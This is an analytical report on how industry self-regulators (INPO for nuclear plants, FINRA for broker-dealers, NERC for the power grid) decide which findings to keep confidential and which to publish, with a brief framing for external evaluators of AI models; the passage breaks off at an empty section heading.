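# Confidential and public findings in industry peer oversight, and what they suggest for AI reviewers

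## What peer reviewers find and who may learn of it

In industry peer oversight, an industry checks the conduct of its own firms, usually alongside a government regulator. A self-regulatory organization, which the industry funds or runs, sets rules for its members, reviews them and sometimes punishes them. A finding is a reviewer's recorded conclusion about a firm, such as a weakness, a rating or a rule violation.

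Suppose reviewers visit a power plant and conclude that its maintenance crews lack the training to keep backup power running. The plant's managers need to know in order to fix the problem. It is less obvious whether rival operators, the insurer, the regulator and nearby residents should know too, and American industries have answered this question in different ways.

### Three organizations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews nuclear plants. Utilities founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough. Much of what outsiders know about its workings comes from *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over utilities. It sets performance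 objectives above the legal minimum, lets each utility choose how to meet them, and relies on pressure from peers. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). New reactor companies have been slower to join. Of nine in a government pilot program, one had joined INPO's program for suppliers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has legal power over the plants. It licenses and inspects them and fines their owners. The NRC does not oversee INPO in a strict sense. Agreements between the two let the NRC monitor INPO's work but are not binding.

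The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates the firms that buy and sell securities for the American public. FINRA's *NASD and NYSE Member Regulation Combine* (2007) announced its opening on July 30, 2007, when the securities dealers' association NASD absorbed the New York Stock Exchange's member regulation operations. FINRA's powers are much greater than INPO's. According to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024), FINRA oversees every broker-dealer that does business with the public, more than 3,300 firms in 2022, and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law. It can expel a firm or bar an individual. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA closely. It reviews FINRA's proposed rules and started 21 inspections of its programs in fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

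The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began in something like INPO's position and has moved toward FINRA's. It grew out of a 1965 blackout that cut power to more than 30 million people, and for over thirty years its rules for the power grid were voluntary. A larger blackout in August 2003 led Congress to call for mandatory rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) says it certified NERC in 2006 to write and enforce them, and NERC's chronology dates the first enforceable rules to June 2007. Penalties can exceed $1 million per day for each violation. According to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, NERC reports a violation and its penalty to FERC in a notice of penalty, and FERC may then approve the penalty, change it, send it back or open its own case.

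### Kinds of finding

In an evaluation, reviewers judge how well a firm performs and recommend changes, without establishing a violation. At the time of GAO's 1991 study, INPO evaluated each operating plant about once every 17 months, and its reports focused on where a plant fell short of INPO's objectives. Since those objectives exceed the legal minimum, a plant could receive many criticisms without breaking the law. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

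An enforcement case concerns an alleged or established rule violation and can end in a penalty. FINRA opens a formal case with a complaint, which is an accusation, and may close it with a decision or a settlement. FINRA's publicity rule, *Release of Disciplinary Complaints, Decisions and Other Information*, requires it to release both complaints and decisions, but a released complaint must carry a notice that nobody has yet ruled on the allegations.

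In June 1989 bad drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick nuclear plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew trying to clear it placed a jumper cable wrongly, two reactor pumps lost power, and the operator shut the reactor down. INPO described the event to the industry in an incident report that the public could not read. NRC staff had drafted a public notice about it but dropped it because it would duplicate INPO's report. GAO counted about 12 notices that the NRC withheld for this reason over two years, during which it issued roughly 90 a year. The bare facts were mostly available anyway, because plants must file public event reports with the NRC, but the public did not see the agency's judgment that the same fault might threaten other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had already sent out, and *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), GAO's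 web page on the recommendation, marks it as implemented.

Reviewers can also report patterns across firms. FINRA started publishing a yearly summary of what its examiners see after some firms asked to learn from the experience of others (FINRA, 2017). For each topic, the 2026 report gives the relevant rules, selected findings and practices that worked.

The closest FINRA equivalent to INPO's confidential plant evaluations is the report from FINRA's regular examinations of firms, not the disciplinary cases it publishes by name. FINRA's *Examination Findings* describes that report as "available only to the relevant firm," and FINRA keeps it at least as confidential as INPO keeps its evaluations. The two reviews do differ, since FINRA's examiners measure a firm against binding rules and INPO's measure a plant against voluntary objectives. INPO has no enforcement cases to publish because the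 NRC handles enforcement. Comparing FINRA with NERC is a better way to judge whether enforcement should be public, because both bring enforcement cases and NERC withholds notices about its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover the security of the grid's computer systems.

### Audiences and separable parts

The first audience for a finding is the firm's managers, because they can fix the fault, and they can fix it sooner if they hear of it early. Since March 2026, a broker-dealer may ask for preliminary findings in writing while the examination is still under way, and FINRA's *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency* reports that most firms that stated a preference have asked for them. The next audience is the board of directors, which can overrule or replace managers who would rather leave the fault alone. After the board, the finding can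 go to other firms in the industry, which may have the same fault and can look for it.

Insurers can use a finding to set premiums. In 1991 INPO gave its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covered plant owners for property damage and the cost of replacement power. The insurers that covered the industry's liability for harm to other people did not get the reports.

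The regulator is the last audience before the public, and it can require repairs. Regulators' access to findings varies. NRC inspectors stationed at a plant had to read INPO's report on it and record that they had, but they were not to keep it, copy it or base regulatory action on it. FERC, by contrast, receives NERC's notices of penalty as formal filings.

A finding need not pass through these audiences in order. The SEC can inspect a FINRA examination that no rival broker-dealer will ever see.

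The other choice is how much of a finding to release. An oversight body can release or withhold each part separately: the fact that a review took place, the firm's name, the rule it broke, the penalty, the technical detail and the date. FERC (2019) asked for comment on a proposal by FERC and NERC staff to split notices of penalty for CIP violations in this way. Each notice would have a public cover letter giving the violator's name, the standards it violated and the amount of the penalty. Nonpublic attachments would describe the violation, the repair and any weakness that an attacker could use. FINRA's yearly report instead gives every firm the substance of selected findings, while the individual examination reports stay private.

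Redaction is the removal of part of a report before publication, whether at the reviewed firm's request or by the reviewer's own choice. For example, FINRA's publicity rule allows it to redact confidential customer information.

A company may want to hide even the fact that it was reviewed. The Department of Justice's guide to freedom-of-information law cites a 2015 ruling that let the government withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program because disclosure could have hurt them commercially. When participation is secret, a firm can also leave a review without the public learning that it took part. Utilities with existing nuclear plants could hardly leave INPO unnoticed, since outsiders know that every nuclear utility belongs.

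Reviewers can also use deadlines to put pressure on a firm. Under conditional publication, a finding stays confidential unless the firm fails to fix the fault by a set date, so whether the public learns of it depends on what the firm does.

| Finding | Widest regular audience | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| INPO plant evaluation (as of 1991) | Member utilities, one insurer, NRC inspectors | That INPO evaluates the plant |
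| FINRA examination report | The firm, with SEC oversight | Patterns across firms, in a yearly report |
| FINRA disciplinary complaint or decision | The public | Nearly everything, after limited redaction |
| NERC notice of penalty outside cybersecurity | The public | The notice |
| NERC notice of penalty under the CIP standards (as of 2019) | FERC | Neither the violator's name nor the technical detail |

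GAO's wording leaves it unclear whether each utility received INPO's reports on all utilities' plants or only its own, so the first row's entry for peers is uncertain.

### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The act does not cover records held by private organizations (Census Bureau, *FOIA Request Process FAQs*), so the public cannot use it to get files directly from INPO, FINRA or NERC. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has objected to the resulting lack of transparency at FINRA. The act normally covers a finding only when an agency holds a copy. The NRC instructs its inspectors to read INPO's evaluations without keeping them, so it has no copies to release.

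When an agency does hold a copy, the outcome often depends on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else. For decades courts asked whether release would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm, although from 1992 the leading appeals court applied a less demanding test to information that firms supplied voluntarily. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in June 2019. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* explains that information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is strictly necessary.

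An agency that promises secrecy strengthens the legal case for withholding what firms submit. The information is no longer confidential once submitted if the agency told firms beforehand that it would be published.

FINRA publishes its cases against brokers, but much of what the SEC finds when overseeing FINRA stays private. Justia's *Public Investors Arbitration v. SEC* (2014) summarizes a ruling that let the SEC use FOIA's Exemption 8, which concerns the supervision of financial institutions, to withhold records of its examinations of FINRA's arbitration program. GAO also left the SEC's specific findings about FINRA out of its public 2024 report because the SEC considered them sensitive.

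### AI developers and two disputed claims

AI developers now face the same decisions, because some of them let outside bodies, called external evaluators, test their models or safeguards. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like that of its staff. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, among other things, meaning a model's ability to cause or materially contribute to severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks.

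Such a finding fits awkwardly into the existing practices. Like an INPO evaluation, it may not show that any rule was broken. Its technical detail could help an attacker, as a description of a weakness in a grid operator's computers could. Many of the people the capability endangers are neither customers of the company nor members of its industry, so they have no part in the review unless someone tells them about it.

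Arguments over whom to tell rest on two claims. The first is that confidentiality encourages candor, making a firm's staff more willing to tell a reviewer about problems and the reviewer more willing to record them bluntly. The second is that publicity deters bad conduct, both in the firm concerned and in others that are watching, because they expect a penalty or a loss of reputation. Both claims could be true, since candor affects how much a reviewer learns and deterrence affects how firms behave when they expect someone to learn of their conduct.

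Neither claim settles who should be able to read a finding. An engineer who would stop talking to reviewers if a newspaper printed the plant's name might not mind an insurer reading the report. INPO's officials told GAO that distributing their reports more widely would reduce openness. At the time, one insurer and the NRC's inspectors were already reading them.

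## Why INPO keeps its nuclear plant evaluations confidential

GAO quotes the Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, as recommending that the nuclear industry "set and police its own standards of excellence." An industry could do this publicly, but INPO chose to keep its plant evaluations private, and its officials have defended this as necessary for doing the work well.

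The utilities had reason to take INPO seriously even without publicity, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

### One evaluation from start to finish

INPO evaluates plants against written performance objectives and criteria, which describe how a well-run plant operates. A marked-up edition from August 1982, which the NRC keeps in its public document library, is 103 pages long. Each evaluation team combines INPO staff with peer evaluators, who are experienced people on loan from other utilities. The peer evaluators know good maintenance from their daily work, and they take what they learn back to their own utilities.

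On site, the team watches crews at work, questions them and compares what it sees with the objectives. In the early 1980s, NRC inspectors went along on some visits. NRC staff who ran the agency's management reviews at the time told GAO that INPO's evaluations resembled theirs but were more comprehensive. The NRC reviews covered operations, maintenance, equipment testing, design changes and training, which gives a fair idea of INPO's scope.

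The team discusses its draft findings with the plant's managers, who can correct factual errors, and then presents its conclusions to the utility's senior executives at an exit meeting. A written report follows some months later. For example, INPO evaluated the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland in August 1982, and the report is dated the end of November. Reports from that period were 26 to 53 pages long.

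INPO also scores each site from one (the best) to four (significant operational problems). When INPO shares lessons from an evaluation with the rest of the industry, it usually leaves out the plant's name. But chief executives learn one another's ratings at a yearly meeting, where an executive whose plant scored badly has to face peers who would also suffer if the plant had an accident.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual company owned by the utilities it insures, so a fire at a badly run plant costs the others money. NEIL considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor evaluation therefore costs a utility money even if it stays confidential.

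### The argument for confidentiality

In 1991, GAO asked whether public disclosure would inhibit INPO's reporting. INPO's officials answered that the "openness and candor" of utilities and their staff would decline, and that INPO would then struggle to get detailed information from the utility concerned and others later.

A supervisor might admit to a reviewer that crews routinely skip a step in a procedure, which no document would show. If that admission could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, the utility would have good reason to have a lawyer present and let its press office comment on the draft. Reviewers would also write differently. An engineer who can call a training program poor when writing for another engineer might say that it has room for improvement when writing for the public.

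INPO's officials also called it counterproductive to publish reports that focus on shortfalls from a standard of excellence, presumably because such reports could make a safe plant look dangerous. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, since INPO could also publish a plant's strengths or explain the standard on the first page.

Their point about incentives is harder to answer. They said a utility that had to account to the public for its evaluation would turn defensive to protect its finances and credibility. It might then do only what was required, and performance across the industry would end up lower. This argument applies even to honest utilities, which would rather be judged against low standards than high ones if the results were public. The utilities that fund INPO would then have a reason to resist raising its objectives.

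Lastly, the officials said that publishing the evaluations would put INPO in the role of a regulator, when its job is to help utilities go well beyond what the law requires. The NRC already regulates the plants, mostly in public.

INPO was an interested party, and GAO recorded its argument without testing it. The officials gave no example of a utility that had stopped talking after a disclosure. When GAO asked NRC staff for their own view, they referred it to INPO's position and to a March 1990 ruling in the NRC's favor in a lawsuit brought by the Critical Mass Energy Project.

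The case for confidentiality also assumes that private pressure can substitute for public pressure. Some of that pressure comes from peers and insurers. Rees argued that some also comes from the NRC, because managers who ignore INPO know that an agency with legal powers backs it. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's private warnings did not prevent the failures that led the NRC to order a shutdown in 1987.

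In 2011, the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modeled on INPO. The commission also warned that oil companies might be reluctant to reveal proprietary information to such a body because they compete with one another.

### What the NRC may see

The NRC and INPO have worked under written agreements since at least June 1981. In *Memorandum of Agreement With INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*, Dircks (1981) told the NRC's commissioners that all parties had signed an arrangement to collect and share data on plant operations. NSAC, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, was a research group that the utilities also supported. The NRC and INPO revised their general agreement in October 1988, according to an NRC index entry. *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (Andersen, 2010) describes a 2010 update that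 only changed the name of an INPO product, which the parties planned to sign at a public meeting. The public can therefore learn the terms of the relationship, but not what INPO finds.

The NRC's access to INPO documents depends on their type. Resident inspectors, who are stationed at a plant, read its evaluation. INPO also writes reports on particular events, such as an equipment failure that might recur elsewhere, and the NRC holds copies of some of these, which it has promised to protect. In the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019), staff explained that the agreement gives the agency no access to the operating experience reports on INPO's internal network.

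The duty to read evaluations came out of a 1990 controversy. A House subcommittee complained that the NRC had granted the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power license without first reviewing certain INPO reports related to its safety. The NRC replied that it did not need to read every INPO document, because utilities must already report significant violations and safety deficiencies to the agency. The commissioners then decided it would be prudent to read the evaluations. Since August 1990, written policy has directed resident inspectors to check whether INPO's results broadly match the NRC's own, and whether the utility has reported every significant safety issue that INPO identified.

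If an INPO evaluation includes an issue that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the inspector can ask the utility what it has done about it, provided the regional administrator agrees. NRC staff interviewed by GAO could not name a case in which this had happened. They said this was because INPO's findings are very general and resident inspectors usually already know about the problems. In reply to a May 1990 letter, the NRC said it reviews INPO's reports to check that they contain no significant adverse safety information that its own inspections had missed.

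This arrangement largely reconciles secrecy with safety. The utility must report a serious hazard to the NRC whether or not INPO has noticed it, so confidentiality covers INPO's judgment of the plant, not the hazard itself. The arrangement is weaker for the many problems that are not yet reportable. INPO exists to find those early, but the policy tells the NRC not to routinely track INPO's recommendations or what utilities do about them.

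Residents of Syracuse, New York, raised a related worry in a letter. They asked how anyone could know that INPO's findings at the nearby Nine Mile One reactor had led to repairs if nobody outside could read the findings. They accepted that organizations may evaluate themselves confidentially, but they believed that INPO was standing in for the NRC.

### GAO's 1991 review

Two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, shared that suspicion and asked GAO to investigate. Between June 1990 and February 1991, GAO examined NRC files of INPO documents and interviewed officials on both sides. It found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. An INPO evaluation would come up in the NRC's licensing hearings only if it bore on a contested point, and NRC staff knew of no case where that had happened.

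The finding is reassuring but limited, because an inspector who looked less closely at an area INPO had praised would leave little trace in the files, especially under a policy that discouraged written references to INPO's work.

GAO found one earlier case in which the NRC openly replaced some of its own reviews with INPO's. The NRC had teams of six to ten experienced inspectors who reviewed how a plant's management controlled its operations and also served as a check on INPO's effectiveness. The teams visited three plants in fiscal year 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. In 1982 the NRC cut the visits to three to six a year "in recognition that similar evaluations" were under way at INPO.

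The NRC later dropped these reviews for a different reason. In the summer of 1984, a review team visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but did not detect the potential for a series of equipment failures that later disabled the system supplying water to the plant's steam generators. The NRC concluded that its inspectors needed to examine the hardware as well as the management, and it replaced the reviews with detailed inspections of individual safety systems. INPO had no part in the team's failure, but the episode shows that a regulator relying on management reviews, whoever carries them out, can miss equipment problems.

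The NRC dropped some public notices, as it did after the Brunswick event, because INPO had already warned the industry, and GAO criticized it for this. In another case, NRC staff were drafting a notice in February 1990 about relief valves with badly adjusted nozzles, which had caused trouble at three plants. A leak in one of these valves could disable the safety system attached to it. INPO sent its own report to the utilities first, and the NRC staff decided that a notice would add nothing.

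The staff were right from an engineer's point of view, since every plant with such valves had the warning. GAO was concerned about the public's access to the information. When a manufacturer had already alerted the industry to a fault, the NRC might also skip its own notice, but it published the manufacturer's report. It could not publish INPO's reports because it had agreed to keep them confidential, so GAO wanted the NRC to issue its own notices even when INPO had already warned the plants.

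Kostmayer and Markey had asked GAO not to seek official comments from the NRC or INPO, so the study contains no formal reply. GAO has since marked its recommendation as implemented. In a letter responding to criticism from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in January 1991, the NRC stated that INPO's evaluations do not replace NRC inspections and are not a basis for the NRC's safety findings.

### Evaluations that the public could once read

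The public has had access to some of INPO's evaluations. In response to a FOIA request, the NRC released a package that includes evaluations of 13 named plants from 1981 to 1983, among them Browns Ferry, Surry, Sequoyah and Palisades. The entry for Beaver Valley is a single page, but most of the others are 30 pages or longer. The NRC also reviewed some of the requested documents and released the factual parts. Another NRC index entry shows that the agency had placed material from an earlier response in its public document room.

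The NRC could release evaluations because it had copies. It later promised more protection and kept fewer documents. One agreement with INPO, listed by the NRC, committed the agency to protect INPO's proprietary documents as far as the law permits. NRC staff told GAO that such an agreement could not keep a document secret if FOIA required its release. The 1990 policy avoids this problem because NRC staff read evaluations without keeping them.

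The 2019 response shows how far practice had moved. Someone who had requested a set of INPO reports in 2008, most or all of them about plant events, had requested them again. The NRC asked INPO for its view, and INPO confirmed that it considered the reports confidential commercial information. The NRC then withheld in full every report it had, under Exemption 4. One of them, about a loss of electrical power at a plant, dates from 1981, judging by its number.

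### Inspection cuts and the current debate

Paul Gunter of the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear raised the prospect of replacement again in 2019, when NRC staff proposed fewer inspections and more self-assessment by the industry. Gunter (2019) feared that INPO would take over what the NRC gave up, without producing public records. He exaggerates some of GAO's findings. For instance, he writes that the NRC "routinely" dropped public notices in favor of INPO's, but GAO counted about 12 such cases over two years in which the NRC issued roughly 180 notices. His concern does not depend on that count, because the public can read NRC inspection reports but not INPO evaluations, so any shift of work from the NRC to INPO shrinks the public record.

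In 2026 the NRC made the largest cut to its inspection program since it introduced the current system in 2000. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed cutting direct inspection at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Emergency preparedness would lose more than half its hours, and security nearly half. The NRC (2026) announced on March 26 that it had adopted the changes.

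King, the NRC's senior staff official, justified the cut by the industry's record:

- Events that brought a reactor measurably closer to an accident had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000.
- Since 2020, emergency shutdowns had run at roughly half the rate of the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
- Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance were about 70 percent less frequent after 2015 than before, though he attributed part of this to changed thresholds for security findings.

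These figures support the claim that plants run better than they used to. They are weaker evidence about how plants will run with fewer inspections, because plants improved while the NRC was inspecting each site for about 2,000 hours a year. King acknowledged that the trends do not show exactly how many hours are enough.

In 1982, the NRC formally counted INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it did not do so during the later cutbacks. The Futurism article *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* claimed that the cutbacks put INPO in charge of matters the NRC used to handle, but the body of King's paper never mentions INPO. In an older and narrower case, which is the clearest example of delegation, the NRC gave INPO some of its authority over training programs for operations and maintenance staff, according to Scott Morris, a former NRC official quoted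 in the same article.

INPO may still receive credit indirectly. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, as saying that the inspection changes "reflect the high levels of industry safety performance." He told Camacho a few weeks later that today's high levels of safety "are possible because of what INPO does." If both statements are right, INPO's private work is part of the reason the NRC believes it can do less in public. Nieh also committed the NRC in March to the principles of an INPO document on continuous improvement, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

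Critics object to leaving plants to check themselves. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed CNN's Nilsen (2026) to Fukushima, where "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems before the 2011 meltdown. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. The Fukushima comparison applies only partly to INPO, whose teams come from outside the utility. It applies better to another change the NRC approved in April. By 2028, utilities will run the mock attacks that test their plants' security, and the NRC will only observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

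The NRC replies that each plant will keep its two resident inspectors, and that the areas it has cut took many hours and produced few findings. In its direction to staff, the NRC (2026) added that it could adjust the program again if it saw a significant decline in safety performance. This safeguard works only if the agency notices the decline in time. King himself said the drawbacks included that fewer inspections could delay the discovery of early signs of trouble, and that some hidden faults might be missed without large team inspections.

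A less noticed part of King's proposal would change what the NRC publishes about its inspections. The agency's public inspection reports include findings of very low safety significance. Under the proposal, inspectors would document such a finding only if the problem had an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown. They would class a problem that might affect reliability in the future as minor and leave it out of the report, though the utility would still have to fix it. King expected fewer published findings and conceded that outside observers might lose confidence in the program. A regional office declined to concur with the paper, and the NRC withheld the text of a staff objection to the screening change from the public release.

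The problems that would no longer appear in the NRC's reports are weaknesses that have not yet caused harm, which are much of what INPO's evaluators look for. INPO may well find them and press the utility to fix them, but residents near the plant would have no way to know whether it had.

New reactor companies would not get even that private check unless they joined INPO. King's cuts apply to existing large plants, and the NRC is writing a separate oversight program for newer designs. INPO's method works on companies whose executives expect to face their peers every year and share an insurer with them. Morris doubted that start-ups would accept the cost unprompted, because they would question any structure "not directly contributing to" their bottom line.

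## Why FINRA publishes its disciplinary records

The simplest reason for FINRA to publish its disciplinary cases is that people with savings can choose their broker. A customer who learns that a firm has overcharged others can move the account elsewhere before losing any money. People who live near a nuclear plant cannot choose its operator, so INPO's evaluations would give them little to act on even if they could read them.

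### The reasons for publication

FINRA gave its reasons in *Regulatory Notice 13-27* (2013), which announced its current publication rule. Publication lets investors consider a broker's disciplinary history before doing business with them, and detailed publication can "deter and prevent future misconduct." Firms can also use other firms' cases to train their staff and check their own procedures, and a firm facing charges can look up how FINRA treated similar conduct.

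The deterrence argument depends on naming the firm. A modest fine barely hurts a large broker-dealer, but the firm may lose business if customers, rivals and other regulators can read about it. Other firms that read the case learn what FINRA looks for and how it penalizes violations. FINRA offered no measurements to support these claims, but researchers have since tested them on brokers' records.

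Publication also lets outsiders judge FINRA's enforcement, although FINRA did not put it that way. A firm can compare its proposed fine with earlier ones, and a journalist or a customer's lawyer can make the same kind of comparison. This matters because FINRA's members fund it, so outsiders may suspect it of going easy on them.

### Rule 8313 before and after 2013

Rule 8313 governs what FINRA releases about its disciplinary cases. Until December 16, 2013, FINRA published a decision under the parties' names only if the decision suspended, expelled or barred someone, imposed monetary sanctions of $10,000 or more, or involved a rule on a list of "designated" rules dating from 1997. FINRA published a complaint only if it alleged a violation of a designated rule. It could release other decisions without names, and its chief executive could release a significant case in the public interest.

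Some information about cases below the thresholds was already available to the public. FINRA had to give a copy of any complaint or decision to anyone who asked for that particular document, and its public lookup service, BrokerCheck, showed summaries of some of these cases. A customer might therefore find a $5,000 fine on BrokerCheck while a compliance officer searching FINRA's disciplinary database for similar cases found nothing. FINRA cited this inconsistency as a reason for the change and pointed out that the SEC publishes its own enforcement actions regardless of the sanction.

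The amendment removed the thresholds. FINRA must now release a copy of every disciplinary complaint and every decision, including settlements. It may add a summary, and may issue a press release only if there is a significant policy or investor protection reason.

| Document | Before December 16, 2013 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Public if it alleged a violation of a designated rule | Public, with a notice that the allegations are unproven |
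| Decision or settlement | Public with names if it met a threshold | Public with names |
| Decision on a person or firm disqualified by law | Public without names | Public with names, if FINRA files it with the SEC |
| Decision on a membership appeal | Public, with redactions at FINRA's discretion | Public, normally with redactions |
| Letter for a minor rule violation | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

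Membership appeals concern firms that want to join FINRA or expand their business. Applicants must submit business plans and contracts, and FINRA often refuses applicants who lack the capacity to do what they propose. FINRA decided that naming these firms would harm them without helping investors enough.

FINRA can also redact customers' details from disciplinary records, and in extraordinary circumstances it may waive publication altogether if release would "violate fundamental notions of fairness or work an injustice." The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors, objected that withholding information out of concern for firms would undermine deterrence. The lawyer Jenice Malecki called the standard vague and suggested that FINRA publish the type and date of any document it withholds, along with the reason.

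The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to FINRA Rule 8313* (2013) records these objections and FINRA's reply that it needed the power for truly unique circumstances. The SEC sided with FINRA, noting that FINRA had held such discretion since the 1990s. Malecki's suggestion would have been little burden for FINRA. Without it, outsiders cannot count the waivers, so they have to trust FINRA's claim that they are rare.

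### What the public sees as a case proceeds

Suppose FINRA's examiners find that a firm has been overcharging customers on bond trades. They refer the matter to FINRA's Enforcement Department, which typically does not start cases itself. Enforcement now offers the firm an introductory meeting, updates it at least every 90 days, and meets with it again to share the findings before proposing formal action.

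If the staff still favor discipline, they tell the firm the proposed charges and the main evidence in what the industry calls a Wells call. The firm generally gets its first chance to contest them in writing after that call, according to the National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms*. The firm now has 30 days to reply. FINRA publishes nothing during this process, which can last for years.

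Most firms then settle. In a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, the firm consents to the findings and the sanction without FINRA issuing a complaint. FINRA publishes the letter, which may be the first the public hears of the case. The firm usually neither admits nor denies the findings, and it can also have a statement about its corrective action made public.

Outsiders learn less about FINRA's own conduct from a published settlement than from a contested decision, because the two sides negotiate the settlement's text. FINRA hired Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement program. Eckert and Paredes (2026), in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, explain that FINRA's bylaws make the National Adjudicatory Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry, responsible for approving settlements.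 The council long ago delegated that job to an office of FINRA staff that is independent of Enforcement. In practice, either that office accepts a settlement, sometimes after changes, or Enforcement and the firm withdraw it, without any direct input from the council. Eckert and Paredes recommended that FINRA reconsider the delegation.

If the firm refuses to settle, FINRA issues a complaint and posts it in its online database with a notice that the allegations are unproven. A hearing panel then decides the case, and FINRA publishes the decision. While an appeal is possible or pending, FINRA must add that the findings and sanctions may still change. The firm can appeal to the council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. When a case reaches the SEC, FINRA must announce the appeal and state whether the sanctions are on hold. If FINRA loses or drops the case, it posts the closing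 order alongside the complaint.

A firm can avoid having a complaint published against it by settling early, but if it fights, the accusation is online from the start. This probably pushes some firms to settle cases they might have won. Firms must also go through FINRA's own appeals and the SEC before they can reach a court, which is another reason to settle.

### BrokerCheck

The disciplinary database is organized by case, while BrokerCheck is organized by firm and person, which suits a customer who has a broker's name and wants to know whether to trust them. BrokerCheck began in 1988 as the Public Disclosure Program, according to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rule 8312* (2014). Its data come from standard forms that firms, brokers and regulators submit to the industry's registration database, so it also covers events in which FINRA played no part, such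 as criminal convictions, customers' lawsuits and other regulators' cases.

Rule 8312 sets out what BrokerCheck shows. For firms, current brokers and anyone who worked as a broker in the past ten years, FINRA releases:

- what the latest registration forms report, including disciplinary events;
- current registrations and the qualification exams the person has passed;
- summaries of certain arbitration awards that customers have won;
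- older customer complaints that no longer appear on the forms, including some that ended in small settlements or were never resolved;
- a comment from the broker or firm, if they have submitted one.

Most of a broker's public record disappears ten years after the broker leaves the industry. FINRA keeps a permanent public record only for people with certain serious events, such as a final regulatory action, a conviction, or an arbitration award against them over their sales practices. In 2013 the SEC let FINRA add settled civil suits by state or foreign regulators to those events. FINRA argued that former brokers may go on to other investment work or positions of trust, and gave the example of a suit over excessive and undisclosed markups that had settled for more than $200,000.

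BrokerCheck also leaves out things a customer might want to know. FINRA does not disclose exam scores or failed exams. When a broker leaves, the firm must file a form stating the reason, but FINRA withholds that reason and any report that the firm was reviewing the broker's conduct internally.

The North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators, objected to such omissions in 2013. It wanted BrokerCheck to show everything in the registration database, including reasons for termination, unless there was a compelling reason not to. The SEC called BrokerCheck a valuable tool and urged FINRA to keep considering such additions. As of August 2026, BrokerCheck still left out reasons for termination under the rule.

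### What FINRA keeps private

FINRA's obligation to publish under Rule 8313 begins when it issues a complaint or a decision, so the rule does not require it to publish examination reports or announce open investigations. Before that point FINRA is much more like INPO. It keeps examination reports private, and its yearly summary names no firms. An investigation of an individual broker may still become public through BrokerCheck, because Rule 8312 allows the release of investigations reported on registration forms unless the authority withdraws or vacates them.

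Some misconduct also ends without a published record. Enforcement can close a matter with a cautionary action letter, an informal warning that is neither a complaint nor a decision under Rule 8313. FINRA may use the letter against the firm in a later case, and it now contacts the firm before sending one so the firm can dispute its conclusions. For technical violations of certain rules, FINRA can issue a minor rule violation letter with a fine of up to $2,500. Its Rapid Remediation program lets firms fix compliance problems without an enforcement case.

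Eckert and Paredes argued for keeping examinations separate from enforcement, for a reason that resembles INPO's argument for confidentiality. They wrote that when enforcement staff openly take part in an examination, a firm may hire outside counsel and treat even a routine review as an adversarial case. They recommended that enforcement staff stay out of meetings with firms until a matter is referred to them, except in urgent cases. Firms in this situation fear punishment more than publicity, but FINRA usually makes formal punishment public.

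They acknowledged that their recommendations reflect personal judgment. They held dozens of meetings, including with FINRA staff, member firms, state regulators, investor advocates and defense lawyers, but they did not analyze FINRA's cases, and examinations were outside the scope of their review. Their view of how firms react is therefore informed opinion and does not establish how much firms withhold when enforcement staff are present.

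### Objections from brokers and their firms

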